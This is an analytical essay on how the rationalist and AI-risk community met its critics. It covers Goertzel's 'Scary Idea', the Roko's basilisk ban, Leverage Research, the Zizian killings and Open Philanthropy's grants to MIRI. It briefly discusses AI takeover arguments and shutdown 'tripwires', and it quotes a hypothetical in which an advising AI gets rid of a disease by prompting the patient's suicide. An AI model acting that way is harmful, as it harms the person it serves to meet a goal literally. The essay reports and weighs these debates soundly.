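In October 2010 he published an essay on what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He wrote it after people influenced by the institute had left many comments on his blog. Some hoped his project would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody, and one compared going ahead without certainty to committing the Holocaust.

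IEET, a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom founded, republished the essay. Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear argument for the Scary Idea. He therefore put one together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them could soon turn into something with little respect for people.
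3. Once AI reaches a certain level, sudden runaway improvement is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Runaway improvement that starts from anything but a provably Friendly design would very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted all four premises. He found the first reasonably plausible but doubted the others. Human values had survived enormous changes, so he considered them fairly robust. He expected AI to climb gradually to the level where runaway improvement became possible, which would give people time to learn. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, because such a proof would depend on physics that might later be revised and on a mathematical definition of friendliness that nobody had. He wanted researchers to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers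 and video game characters, study their ethics by experiment, and only then decide whether to go further.

In the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel* (2010), several people tried to supply the missing document setting out the argument Goertzel wanted. The best candidate was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk. One reader searched it, found little resembling that argument, and by Halloween had concluded that no such document existed. Another found Goertzel's complaint odd because the argument he had pieced together was the one they had been reading on the site. Both readers could be right, since Goertzel had evidently understood the argument but could find only its outline, without careful support for the last three claims.

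Some of the debate was very good. One critic argued that a superintelligence would keep people around as trading partners. In economics, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. Others replied patiently that this holds only if the stronger party can't turn the weaker one into something more useful. Countries can't do that to their neighbours, but a superintelligence might be able to do it to people. The critic also got a lot of downvotes and advice to read the Sequences.

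In *Ben Goertzel*, a reader quoted a mock dialogue that Goertzel had written from his own experience. In the dialogue, an institute supporter tells him that his AI will almost surely kill everyone, and that the reasons are complex but he would understand them if he read LessWrong. Goertzel says he has read it and asks for a systematic version of the argument. The supporter admits that nobody has had time to write one.

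The institute engaged with Goertzel in public. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opened a long written debate between him and the institute's director in January 2012, with the director first listing what they agreed on. Two years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the case at book length. Goertzel can't take credit for the book, but he was right in 2010 that believers were asking people to accept a conclusion before anyone had properly written out the reasons for it.

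### The deleted post

Yudkowsky responded very differently to Roko's basilisk, the 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew about it and didn't help to build it. Roko had reported that such ideas had given somebody at the institute terrible nightmares. IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as replying, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He argued that a superintelligence would have a motive to carry out such a threat only if people thought about it in enough detail, so Roko was helping to create the danger he described. Yudkowsky then deleted Roko's post and banned discussion of the topic.

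According to LessWrong's entry *Roko's basilisk*, the ban lasted several years and was part of a general policy against information hazards, meaning ideas that could harm the people who learn them. The ban had the opposite of its intended effect, because people on other websites were much more interested in the idea once it was forbidden than they would have been if it were merely bad. It also didn't keep the post from every regular reader, since one had already received a copy through a news feed and said it was like arguments they had heard before.

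Yudkowsky has denied that he deleted the post because he thought its argument was sound, and most LessWrong members never accepted the argument. But according to the Alignment Forum's copy of *Roko's basilisk*, sites such as RationalWiki spread the impression that they had. For years LessWrong was the one place where members couldn't publish a refutation. In 2014, after the webcomic *xkcd* joked about the affair, Yudkowsky complained about outside accounts of it. A user in the discussion *Today's xkcd* replied that he had little right to complain because he had censored the subject himself.

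The person who judged the post dangerous also ran the site, and he forbade the discussion that could have shown he was wrong. A forum may still sometimes have good reason to remove a post, for example if it explains how to make a pathogen.

### Pascal's scams

Supporters who couldn't show Goertzel that disaster was likely often fell back on arguing that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would kill everyone. In 2012 Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, attacked this reasoning as a "Pascal's scam", a name based on Pascal's wager. He applied the term to movements that ask people to hope for or worry about something very improbable because the consequences would be enormous, and he confirmed that he had believers in the Singularity in mind. *[LINK] Nick Szabo* quotes the main passage, which criticises a mistake in reasoning and offers no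 evidence of deliberate fraud, despite the word "scam".

Szabo's example is a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. Its expected value is

0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000,

so someone who doesn't mind risk should be willing to spend almost $1 million on it. That would be sensible in a lottery with known odds. Outside lotteries, Szabo argued, a low probability is almost always a sign of poor evidence. Suppose 100 groups each ask for $900,000 to pursue such a prize, and each puts its odds at 1 in 1,000 when they are really one in a million. A donor who pays them all spends $90 million for an expected return of $100,000.

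A LessWrong reader called this "a terrible misrepresentation", because Yudkowsky and the institute's staff had explicitly rejected such reasoning and thought an AI disaster was quite probable. That is a fair defence of the staff but not of all their supporters, one of whom had written in the 2010 discussion of Goertzel's essay that "weak beliefs multiplied by astronomical value lead to the same drastic actions".

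Critics in the thread then improved on Szabo's point by arguing that a donor needs to know how much the money would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is. If the chance of disaster is 20% when the institute is poor and 19.9999% when it is rich, the danger is serious, but the donor is still betting on a one-in-a-million chance that the money prevents disaster. Another member replied that nobody could say in advance whether the problem was nearly impossible or fairly easy. Known physics rules out perpetual motion, but nothing comparable ruled out progress on Friendly AI.

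The discussion deteriorated after a member accused one of the harshest critics of posing as somebody else on a second account, because both accounts had used the unusual word "Ghmm". The second account made the critic's arguments easier to dismiss, though it didn't weaken them. Nobody seems to have changed position, and the question about the effect of donations remained open.

### An accusation about timelines

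Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a related charge in her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that people in the field have incentives to claim that human-level AI is near, because urgency attracts money and talent. She also described how urgency discourages checking. If a rival might soon build a dangerous machine, the responsible people must build one first and discuss their strategy in private, where outsiders can't examine the case for urgency.

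A reader on LessWrong agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, for much the reasons she gave. But he objected to calling it a "scam" when honest people are unconsciously biased. He said that if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everybody else, she would rightly be offended. He also pointed out that most people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, and that some of her targets were professors.

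He was right about the word, because to show fraud, Taylor would have needed evidence that people were giving dates they didn't believe. He was less convincing about non-profits, since they also have to raise money, and a charity that expects a crisis in ten years can make a more urgent appeal than one that expects it in a hundred. AI has since advanced very quickly, so the short timelines of 2019 look better now. That doesn't answer Taylor's complaint about secrecy, because people who gave the right dates could still have kept others from checking them.

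### Who got a proper answer

All these critics got somewhat substantive replies, and members often upvoted criticism. A post in November 2010 about what the institute ought to publish ended with 36 points, and one about risks other than AI with 40, but another asking whether humanity should start a galactic civilisation at all ended with minus 11. Readers also openly rebuked Yudkowsky for his manners, which members of a cult rarely do to their leader.

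The leading figures changed their minds much less often. Yudkowsky apologised to XiXiDu for misjudging him as a person but conceded none of his arguments. Critics had more success when they asked for something the institute could supply, such as a clearer account of its reasons, than when they said its central belief was wrong. This may be because the belief was sound, or because its holders were too committed to it to give it up.

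Standing helped some critics get a better response. XiXiDu got a warmer hearing once Yudkowsky knew he was a donor, Goertzel got a debate with the director, and Karnofsky, who advised donors, got long replies to his critical review in 2012. But being a regular contributor didn't protect Roko, and nobody on the site had the standing to overrule Yudkowsky when he banned a topic.

Critics were also repeatedly told to read more. That is reasonable when the answer is already in print, but the Sequences run to hundreds of essays, and most people who doubt an idea won't read that many to be allowed to object. Those who do finish are mostly people who liked the early essays, which is the filter Trammell described.

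Some later defenders treated disagreement as a mistake to be explained. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sorted sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which left no category for arguments that are correct. They reject the objection that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of conditions, any of which might fail, on the grounds that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it gets more sophisticated. That may be true, but it doesn't show that all the conditions for human extinction will be met.

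### The transhumanists still disagree

Friendly AI began among transhumanists, but they have never all accepted it. Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky, all veterans of the Extropians list, argued about it again online on 9 January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate, and its writer says he is firmly on the transhumanist side.

Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. Its supporters had hoped to design a mind they understood, but nobody can properly inspect how today's language models work. He expects a superintelligence built with such methods to kill everyone. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that break it. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if enforcing the treaty led to a conventional war.

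The others thought that not building advanced AI might be more dangerous than building it. Several of them preferred many layers of imperfect safeguards to the perfect one Yudkowsky demanded. More argued that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help prevent this. Goertzel had made the same point in 2010, when he joked that people who held back beneficial AI out of speculative fears were killing his grandmother.

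This part of the dispute depends on how much delaying advanced AI would reduce the risk of extinction, and on whether future generations count. About 150,000 people die every day, or some 550 million in ten years. If advanced AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to about 7% as many deaths as the extinction of the eight billion people now living. If only people alive today count, the delay is therefore justified when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about seven percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks it would reduce the risk by far more than that. Someone who thinks the whole risk is 2% should side with More, unless they also count future generations, as Bostrom does. In that case, even a tiny reduction would justify the delay.

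Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." They had discussed these questions on good terms since the late 1990s, with ample opportunity to hear each other's reasons. Yudkowsky changed sides in the early 2000s, and none of the other three followed him.

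## What went wrong in groups formed around a leader

More and Yudkowsky could disagree for 25 years and stay on good terms partly because neither employed, housed or counselled the other. Members of some groups in these communities were employed, housed or counselled by the person whose ideas they were supposed to be judging. Karma, bets and critical essays test what people write but reveal little about how they treat the people they live or work with, and critics have very little to test when a group publishes almost nothing.

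### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, a philosopher by training, founded Leverage Research in 2011. Its members wanted to improve the world as effectively as they could, and they spent much of their time on psychology, hoping to make people more capable. They lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland.

The main theory, Anders's own Connection Theory, claimed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Trainers used it to diagram their colleagues' minds and solve their problems. According to Ozy Brennan's 2025 article for Asterisk, members also practised "belief reporting", which meant firmly intending to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them, treat this as a discovery, and end the relationship.

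When researchers noticed that the theory left a lot out, they turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons". The word began as a metaphor, but many gradually took it more literally. People sometimes had to work around somebody's belief in magic even to decide whose turn it was to fetch the groceries. The organisation broke up in 2019, after factions fought each other with occult rituals.

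Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published her account on 13 October 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation. She described long sessions in which her group searched its members' minds for demons that a rival group had supposedly planted. She also wrote that she had symptoms of trauma after leaving, and that members felt pressure not to talk about the organisation.

Anders had the most authority, but Brennan's interviewees insisted that there was no single wrongdoer. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks from sessions she had undergone herself. Leverage supplied many researchers with housing, meals, therapy and most of their friends, so anyone who complained about a trainer could risk losing all of these. Because research groups kept their work secret even from each other, the healthier ones couldn't act as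 a check on the rest.

Outsiders had some warning. In 2018 an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned how little Leverage had produced in its years of work. Three years later *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a LessWrong post, set out basic facts that people close to the group already knew but nobody had collected in public. Its author thought it was an important time to speak because Anders was seeking money for new work. Plenty of people had evidently known enough to be wary, but a newcomer or donor who didn't know them had no easy way to find out.

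After Curzi's account, Anders published a letter of sympathy for people who had had bad experiences, and Leverage commissioned an inquiry. Anders also discussed the matter with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, on 23 October. *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, the LessWrong discussion of Curzi's account, links to a transcript posted later. Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations, defended the organisation that December as an attempt at something hard.

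LessWrong's *About Leverage Research* reports a rough consensus that the group harmed at least some of its members. People still disagree about whether it was a cult or a difficult project whose members had a right to take risks with their own lives. The argument that members consented to the risks is weaker when a person's employer is also their landlord and therapist.

The new Leverage has a narrower purpose, separates work from private life and explains itself more in public. These changes began with the restructuring in 2019, so Curzi's account can't have prompted them. Leverage reformed because it had collapsed, and the wider community learned most of the reasons for the collapse two years later.

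### MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality

A few days after Curzi's essay appeared, Jessica Taylor, whose essay on AI timelines had caused a quarrel in 2019, published an account of her time at MIRI and around CFAR. She was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had a psychotic episode in 2017. She modelled her account on Curzi's, examining how far each of a similar set of complaints applied to her own experience.

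Secrecy was one problem. Taylor wrote that colleagues treated some ideas about AI as too dangerous to share, and that people had discouraged her from writing publicly about when AI might arrive. She also recalled someone in the community telling her that if she doubted AI would come soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. The remark turned a disagreement about evidence into a question of whether she was arrogant. If such remarks were common, researchers had a reason to keep their doubts to themselves, even in an organisation whose founder had written essays against doing so.

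Many readers disputed the comparison with Leverage. Some thought it unfair to Curzi because Taylor's essay drew attention away from hers, and other people who had worked at MIRI and CFAR remembered them differently. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that Taylor had left out the influence of an informal circle she had belonged to, separate from both organisations, which saw ordinary society as hopelessly corrupt and encouraged people to break free of its conditioning. He thought this circle explained more of the trouble than MIRI or CFAR did, but Taylor disagreed.

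Neither Taylor nor Alexander could establish what caused her psychosis. Taylor knew what people had said to her, but even the person who has psychosis can rarely trace its onset to one influence. Alexander was describing a circle he didn't belong to. Both could be partly right, since someone who spends the day among colleagues who fear dangerous ideas may be more vulnerable to friends who think society is lying to them.

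If Alexander was right, the problem was harder to fix, because an informal circle has nobody in charge. A worried colleague at MIRI could have complained to its director or board, but neither MIRI nor CFAR could discipline people who didn't work there.

Brennan judges CFAR much less harshly than Leverage. CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between designing lessons, managing staff and giving therapy. But it mostly tried its techniques for about an hour each on outside volunteers, who could say they disliked an exercise and go home. It dropped techniques that didn't seem to leave people happier or better off.

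It is hard to identify any reform that came out of the dispute. MIRI had announced in 2018, after Taylor left, that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Taylor's account of secrecy seems to have led to no more change than her 2019 complaint about timelines, though this time there were hundreds of comments, including some from people at the organisations.

### The Zizians

The third case ended in deaths. The press calls the group the Zizians after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a blogger who had attended CFAR's events and then turned against CFAR and MIRI. In *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, Ramer (2026) describes very bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender, veganism and the treatment of animals. The authorities call LaSota the group's leader. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizians" and denies that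 she and her friends formed a cult.

Investigators have linked the group to six deaths:

- One member died during an attack on a California landlord, Curtis Lind, in 2022.
- Lind himself died in a later attack. He had been the main witness in the case against several members.
- Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, died in a shooting at their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022.
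- A US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and another member died in a shootout on a Vermont highway in January 2025.

In June 2026 prosecutors charged the couple's daughter, Michelle Zajko, with their murder. According to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026), prosecutors say that a car brought at least two people to the house, that a recording caught someone saying "Mom", and that ballistic evidence from the scene matches shell casings from the yard of Zajko's Vermont house. They also describe messages on her phone that listed mistakes in the killing, such as leaving the casings behind. The gun is still missing, and the district attorney conceded that he had no "smoking gun". Zajko denies the charge and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

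The Vermont case is moving slowly too. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Her lawyer questioned the accuracy of law enforcement accounts of the shooting (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). By July the defence had waited 18 months for prosecutors to share their evidence, and it feared that officers might delete material from their private phones (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). The hearing that September was the first in more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

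LaSota faces trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland, along with a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. A judge had agreed to have her competence evaluated, but by 12 November she was set to represent herself in the federal case, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

The wider community had an early sign of trouble in November 2019, three years before the first death, when police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a site in northern California where CFAR was holding a reunion. The protesters, who wore masks and robes, accused CFAR and MIRI of serious misconduct, including mistreating transgender women. The protest was good reason to keep a distance from the group, but a disruptive protest is a very poor predictor of murder.

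The police did no better for a long time, even with powers no forum has. They questioned Zajko soon after her parents died, and a few weeks later briefly held her at a Pennsylvania hotel where LaSota was also staying. They released her, and prosecutors took about three and a half years to charge her. The community's failure to foresee the violence is therefore weak evidence of how well it vets people. It might have noticed sooner that members were dropping out of contact. Several of Brennan's interviewees said the main sign that somebody had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months.

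### Why such groups form here

Brennan interviewed ten people connected with several of these groups, and others who remembered the early community. Most of the interviewees said that the beliefs were the main cause of what went wrong in these groups, whereas academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as secondary, a cover for isolation, threats and lack of sleep.

Isolation still made the beliefs easier to hold. People check their ideas against the reactions of those around them, so someone who meets four believers and no critics will feel that everyone agrees. This is an information cascade within one household. The leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, reportedly exploited this effect. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he asked several others what they thought. If three sided with the objector and one sided with him, he sent his supporter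 to talk to the objector.

Ordinary community members sometimes made the isolation worse without meaning to. People from Leverage had to defend or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer of them. Gossip was the community's main way of warning people about Leverage, but it also helped cut Leverage's members off from the friends best placed to tell them that something was wrong. Brennan advises staying in touch with anyone in such a group and having normal conversations with them, without attacking the group.

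High stakes have a similar effect on judgement. Someone who believes that AI will probably end humanity unless a few people make a heroic effort may find it hard to care about ordinary work. But most people lack the skills for AI research or policy, and those with serious personal problems are the least likely to find a job in either field. They may join whatever project will have them, or spend years trying to fix their own minds so that they can be useful. An interviewee who knew about the Zizians said this story about AI "makes it easy for small things to seem very big", so that an argument about washing the dishes could feel as serious as a gunfight.

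When a group adopts a single theory of the mind, the person who interprets it best gains great power over everyone else. If the theory is that people hide their real motives from themselves, the leader can always explain away the feelings of a member who objects. The leader of Black Lotus taught that every human choice conceals a selfish motive, and one former member thought this teaching did more damage than anything else in the group. That member took a long time to trust people again.

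Rationalists also have principled reasons for distrusting ordinary judgement. They admire people who take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever an argument implies, and some of their unusual conclusions have been right, such as their early alarm about COVID-19, which Brennan mentions. But people who distrust experts and aren't confident in their own reasoning will probably look for somebody who seems wiser than both. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

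Brennan reports that for years the Zizians defended an unusual version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which people should always escalate when someone threatens them. This policy can deter threats. Suppose a blackmailer gains $10 if the victim gives in and loses $50 if the victim fights. The threat is profitable only if the chance of a fight is below one in six, so no sensible blackmailer would threaten someone known always to fight. But a stranger who doesn't know about the policy may make the threat anyway, causing a fight that giving in would have avoided. Brennan thinks the group's violence followed directly from this belief, but also calls any account of the group speculative because it has no former members to interview.

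Beliefs can't be the whole explanation. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, recruited people with much the same ideas as the troubled groups. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and told himself each morning that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. He learned to program and now gives to charity from his salary. Residents recalled learning to drive, writing posts and helping someone immigrate, while people in the troubled groups recalled ten-hour conversations about each other's motives.

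Leverage offers a closer comparison, because its groups shared a leader and a culture. The group that worked on a cryptocurrency was fairly healthy, while those that worked on Connection Theory had a cultish reputation even inside the organisation. Whether a cryptocurrency works doesn't depend on who is in charge, but trainers had no similar test that could show their theory of someone's mind was wrong. Troubled people may also have gravitated to the Connection Theory groups. Leverage was reluctant to fire anyone and moved poor fits between groups, so some of the difference may have come from who ended up in each group.

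### How unusual these groups are

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of them seem to have harmed nobody. Half a dozen groups are too few to support firm conclusions about causes. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and murder happen everywhere, but they attract far more attention when the accused have an elaborate philosophy.

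Rough arithmetic supports this doubt. Americans commit about six homicides a year for every 100,000 people, so 10,000 average Americans would commit about six in a decade. Even if the Zizians are guilty of all four killings of outsiders, the total isn't obviously high. However, nobody knows how many rationalists there are, and they are richer and better educated than average, so the expected number should be lower. All four deaths also involve one tiny group, so they are more like one extreme event than four separate ones.

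Homicide is a poor measure of what happened at Leverage or in Black Lotus. The right comparison for those groups is with start-ups, activist houses and religious communes whose members also live together and believe in a mission. Brennan notes that Bay Area groups outside the rationalist community, from the Esalen Institute onwards, have also become absorbed in their members' psychology. Researchers could choose a sample of such groups before knowing how they turned out, then count how many did serious harm. Without that count, Brennan's list of causes may describe intense groups in general.

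The strongest evidence in the community's favour is that its own members did much to expose these problems. Curzi and Taylor published their accounts under their own names, LessWrong users wrote hundreds of comments on them, and *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, published Brennan's article. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, and thinks these ties led to unusually frank answers. The same ties may also have made some criticisms harder to write.

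These accounts mostly came too late to help the people inside the groups, but they can still serve as warnings to others. Someone thinking of joining Leverage today can read both Curzi's and Cathleen's accounts of it. Brennan left some of the apparently harmless groups unnamed to protect their privacy, so a newcomer invited to live with one of those would still have to ask other people about it.

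## Whether donors test the people they fund

A donor can demand answers that a newcomer to a group house can't, because a charity that wants the donor's money has a reason to reply. Holden Karnofsky used this advantage more thoroughly than anyone else in this report. Between 2011 and 2016 he refused to recommend the Singularity Institute, decided it had been right to worry about AI, and then helped give it money while still doubting its research. He explained most of these steps in public, so outsiders can see what he checked and what he took on trust.

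### The case against the Singularity Institute

People kept asking GiveWell, Karnofsky's charity evaluator, to assess the institute. Early on, he thought that AI risk deserved discussion but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors (GiveWell 2010).

In February 2011 Karnofsky asked some of the institute's staff to list everything it was doing. The notes in GiveWell (2011) begin with a plan to have eminent experts make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. When one of the institute's defenders later complained that Karnofsky had interviewed the wrong people, Karnofsky replied that Michael Vassar, who then ran the institute, had arranged the meeting.

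He also questioned Jaan Tallinn, who was already a major donor. In the transcript from GiveWell (2011), Tallinn cited a Google developer who thought people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn hoped for inventions such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it misbehaved. But he admitted that it was hard to say what such tools were worth, and that his knowledge of the institute's research was limited.

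In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The one he pressed hardest was that the institute had ignored "tool" AI. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would choose the route and drive the car along it. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, and they differ only in whether they then report that action or carry it out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked like Google Maps and that a very intelligent program could too. People could then use it to study safety before anybody built an agent.

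He considered the institute's own plan far more dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the best-qualified people alive had checked the design of a Friendly AI, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would not matter to how AI developed.

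Karnofsky then looked for outside signs that the institute was good at its job, and found few. Its best-known supporters were Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but neither had endorsed its specific arguments on the record, and after watching them speak he suspected that they disagreed with it. The staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, yet they had no commercial successes, major prizes or clear innovations to support this. Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality but didn't think they proved he was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that the writer could play. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating.

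Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, read a draft and agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He later acknowledged that for years it had lacked a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, all of which a beginner's guide to non-profits would have recommended. He didn't think a shortage of money explained this.

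Yudkowsky conceded much less about tool AI. He argued that advice can be dangerous too, using a reader's example in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI predicts certain death, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software acts without asking anyone, and that Minsky, Good and other prominent thinkers hadn't seen tool AI as the obvious answer either. Karnofsky was right that the institute should have published a reply sooner. Yudkowsky, though, correctly expected people to want more than advice, and AI companies now sell agents.

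### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important subject has experts, and that experts on AI had stayed silent about the institute because they knew of strong objections to its views. He guessed that tool AI was one of these objections. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he gradually found that he was wrong.

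Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing those questions. Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong objections he had imagined didn't exist.

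He also learned more about the technology. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, building an agent looked easier than building a tool. People found it very hard to see how a deep learning system reached its answers, so a tool might not be able to explain its advice. He had considered both possibilities in 2012 and thought them unlikely.

This was a real test of a belief, and he reported that the belief had failed. But the result supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. If most AI researchers had never thought about the question, their silence in 2012 was weak evidence against the institute, and their lack of good objections in 2014 was weak evidence for it. Ben Garfinkel made a similar point some years later in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He supported expanding the field but thought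 its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and many careers that depended on them.

Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he decided to give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. He called them the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group". He also valued criticism from people who rejected the whole project, but expected the most useful criticism to come from people who shared its goals. Those people know the arguments best, but they are also the least likely to notice a mistake they all share.

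Karnofsky himself raised his changing social circle as another possible influence. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before joining Open Philanthropy and who introduced him to other people's views. Karnofsky thought the change in his social circle had been a minor factor, but he was poorly placed to judge.

Karnofsky (2016) summarized this history in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* on 6 September 2016. The same day, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, its largest grant until then.

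### What reviewers thought of MIRI's research

Karnofsky now accepted that the problem was real, but he still needed to know whether MIRI was good at solving it. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Four of the results were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself.

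Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and asked for secrecy, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, assessed it after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names.

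Most reviewers found the work technically difficult but unimpressive. One paper did much better, though Open Philanthropy had found only one outsider qualified to review it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement looks good now, since deep learning has produced nearly all of the recent progress in AI.

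Several people involved had ties to MIRI that might have softened the verdict. Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute, and Christiano had worked with MIRI's researchers. Muehlhauser had left MIRI in 2015 to join Karnofsky's staff, although the published decision mainly represented the opinions of three other people. The verdict was still harsh, which is fairly good evidence that these ties didn't control it.

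MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If that was true, their low opinion was weak evidence about the quality of the research. But a weak research group could make the same prediction, and a donor who accepts it loses the main way to tell weak groups from strong ones.

Open Philanthropy considered anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year and settled on $500,000. One reason for the grant was that most of the advisers may have missed something, since Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the others and was also the most optimistic about MIRI. The other reasons had little to do with the quality of the papers. Open Philanthropy wanted to reward MIRI for describing the problem early, to bring more people into the field, and to pay for the time MIRI's staff had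 spent on the review. It also shared MIRI's values, although it thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject. The review did test MIRI's research, and although MIRI did poorly, it received a third of the largest amount under consideration.

### How the grants grew

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but it gave MIRI a much larger grant after one.

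| Year | Grant to MIRI | What mainly decided the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Doubts about the research, set against other benefits |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very favourable review |
| 2019 | About $2.65 million over two years | A committee's average |
| 2020 | About $7.7 million over two years | A committee's average |

The 2017 review concerned "logical induction", the result that MIRI had kept confidential a year earlier. This is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and for improving those probabilities over time. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), nobody of similar standing had been so enthusiastic before. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of most of its advisers'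 opinions, but it now saw a better case that MIRI's unusual approach might prove extremely valuable.

A donor who keeps asking experts will eventually find an enthusiast. If each expert has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre result, the chance that at least one of ten will love it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Nobody outside Open Philanthropy knows how many people it asked about this result. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm is a decent reason to keep an unusual project going, but a weaker reason to raise its funding from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year.

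From 2019 a committee of staff and trusted advisers set the amounts. Members read and discussed material from grantees such as MIRI, then each divided a fixed budget among them, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy says it tried this because it felt it wasn't vetting these groups as closely as it wanted to, and because it thought other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. Those donors risked joining an information cascade, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for warning them.

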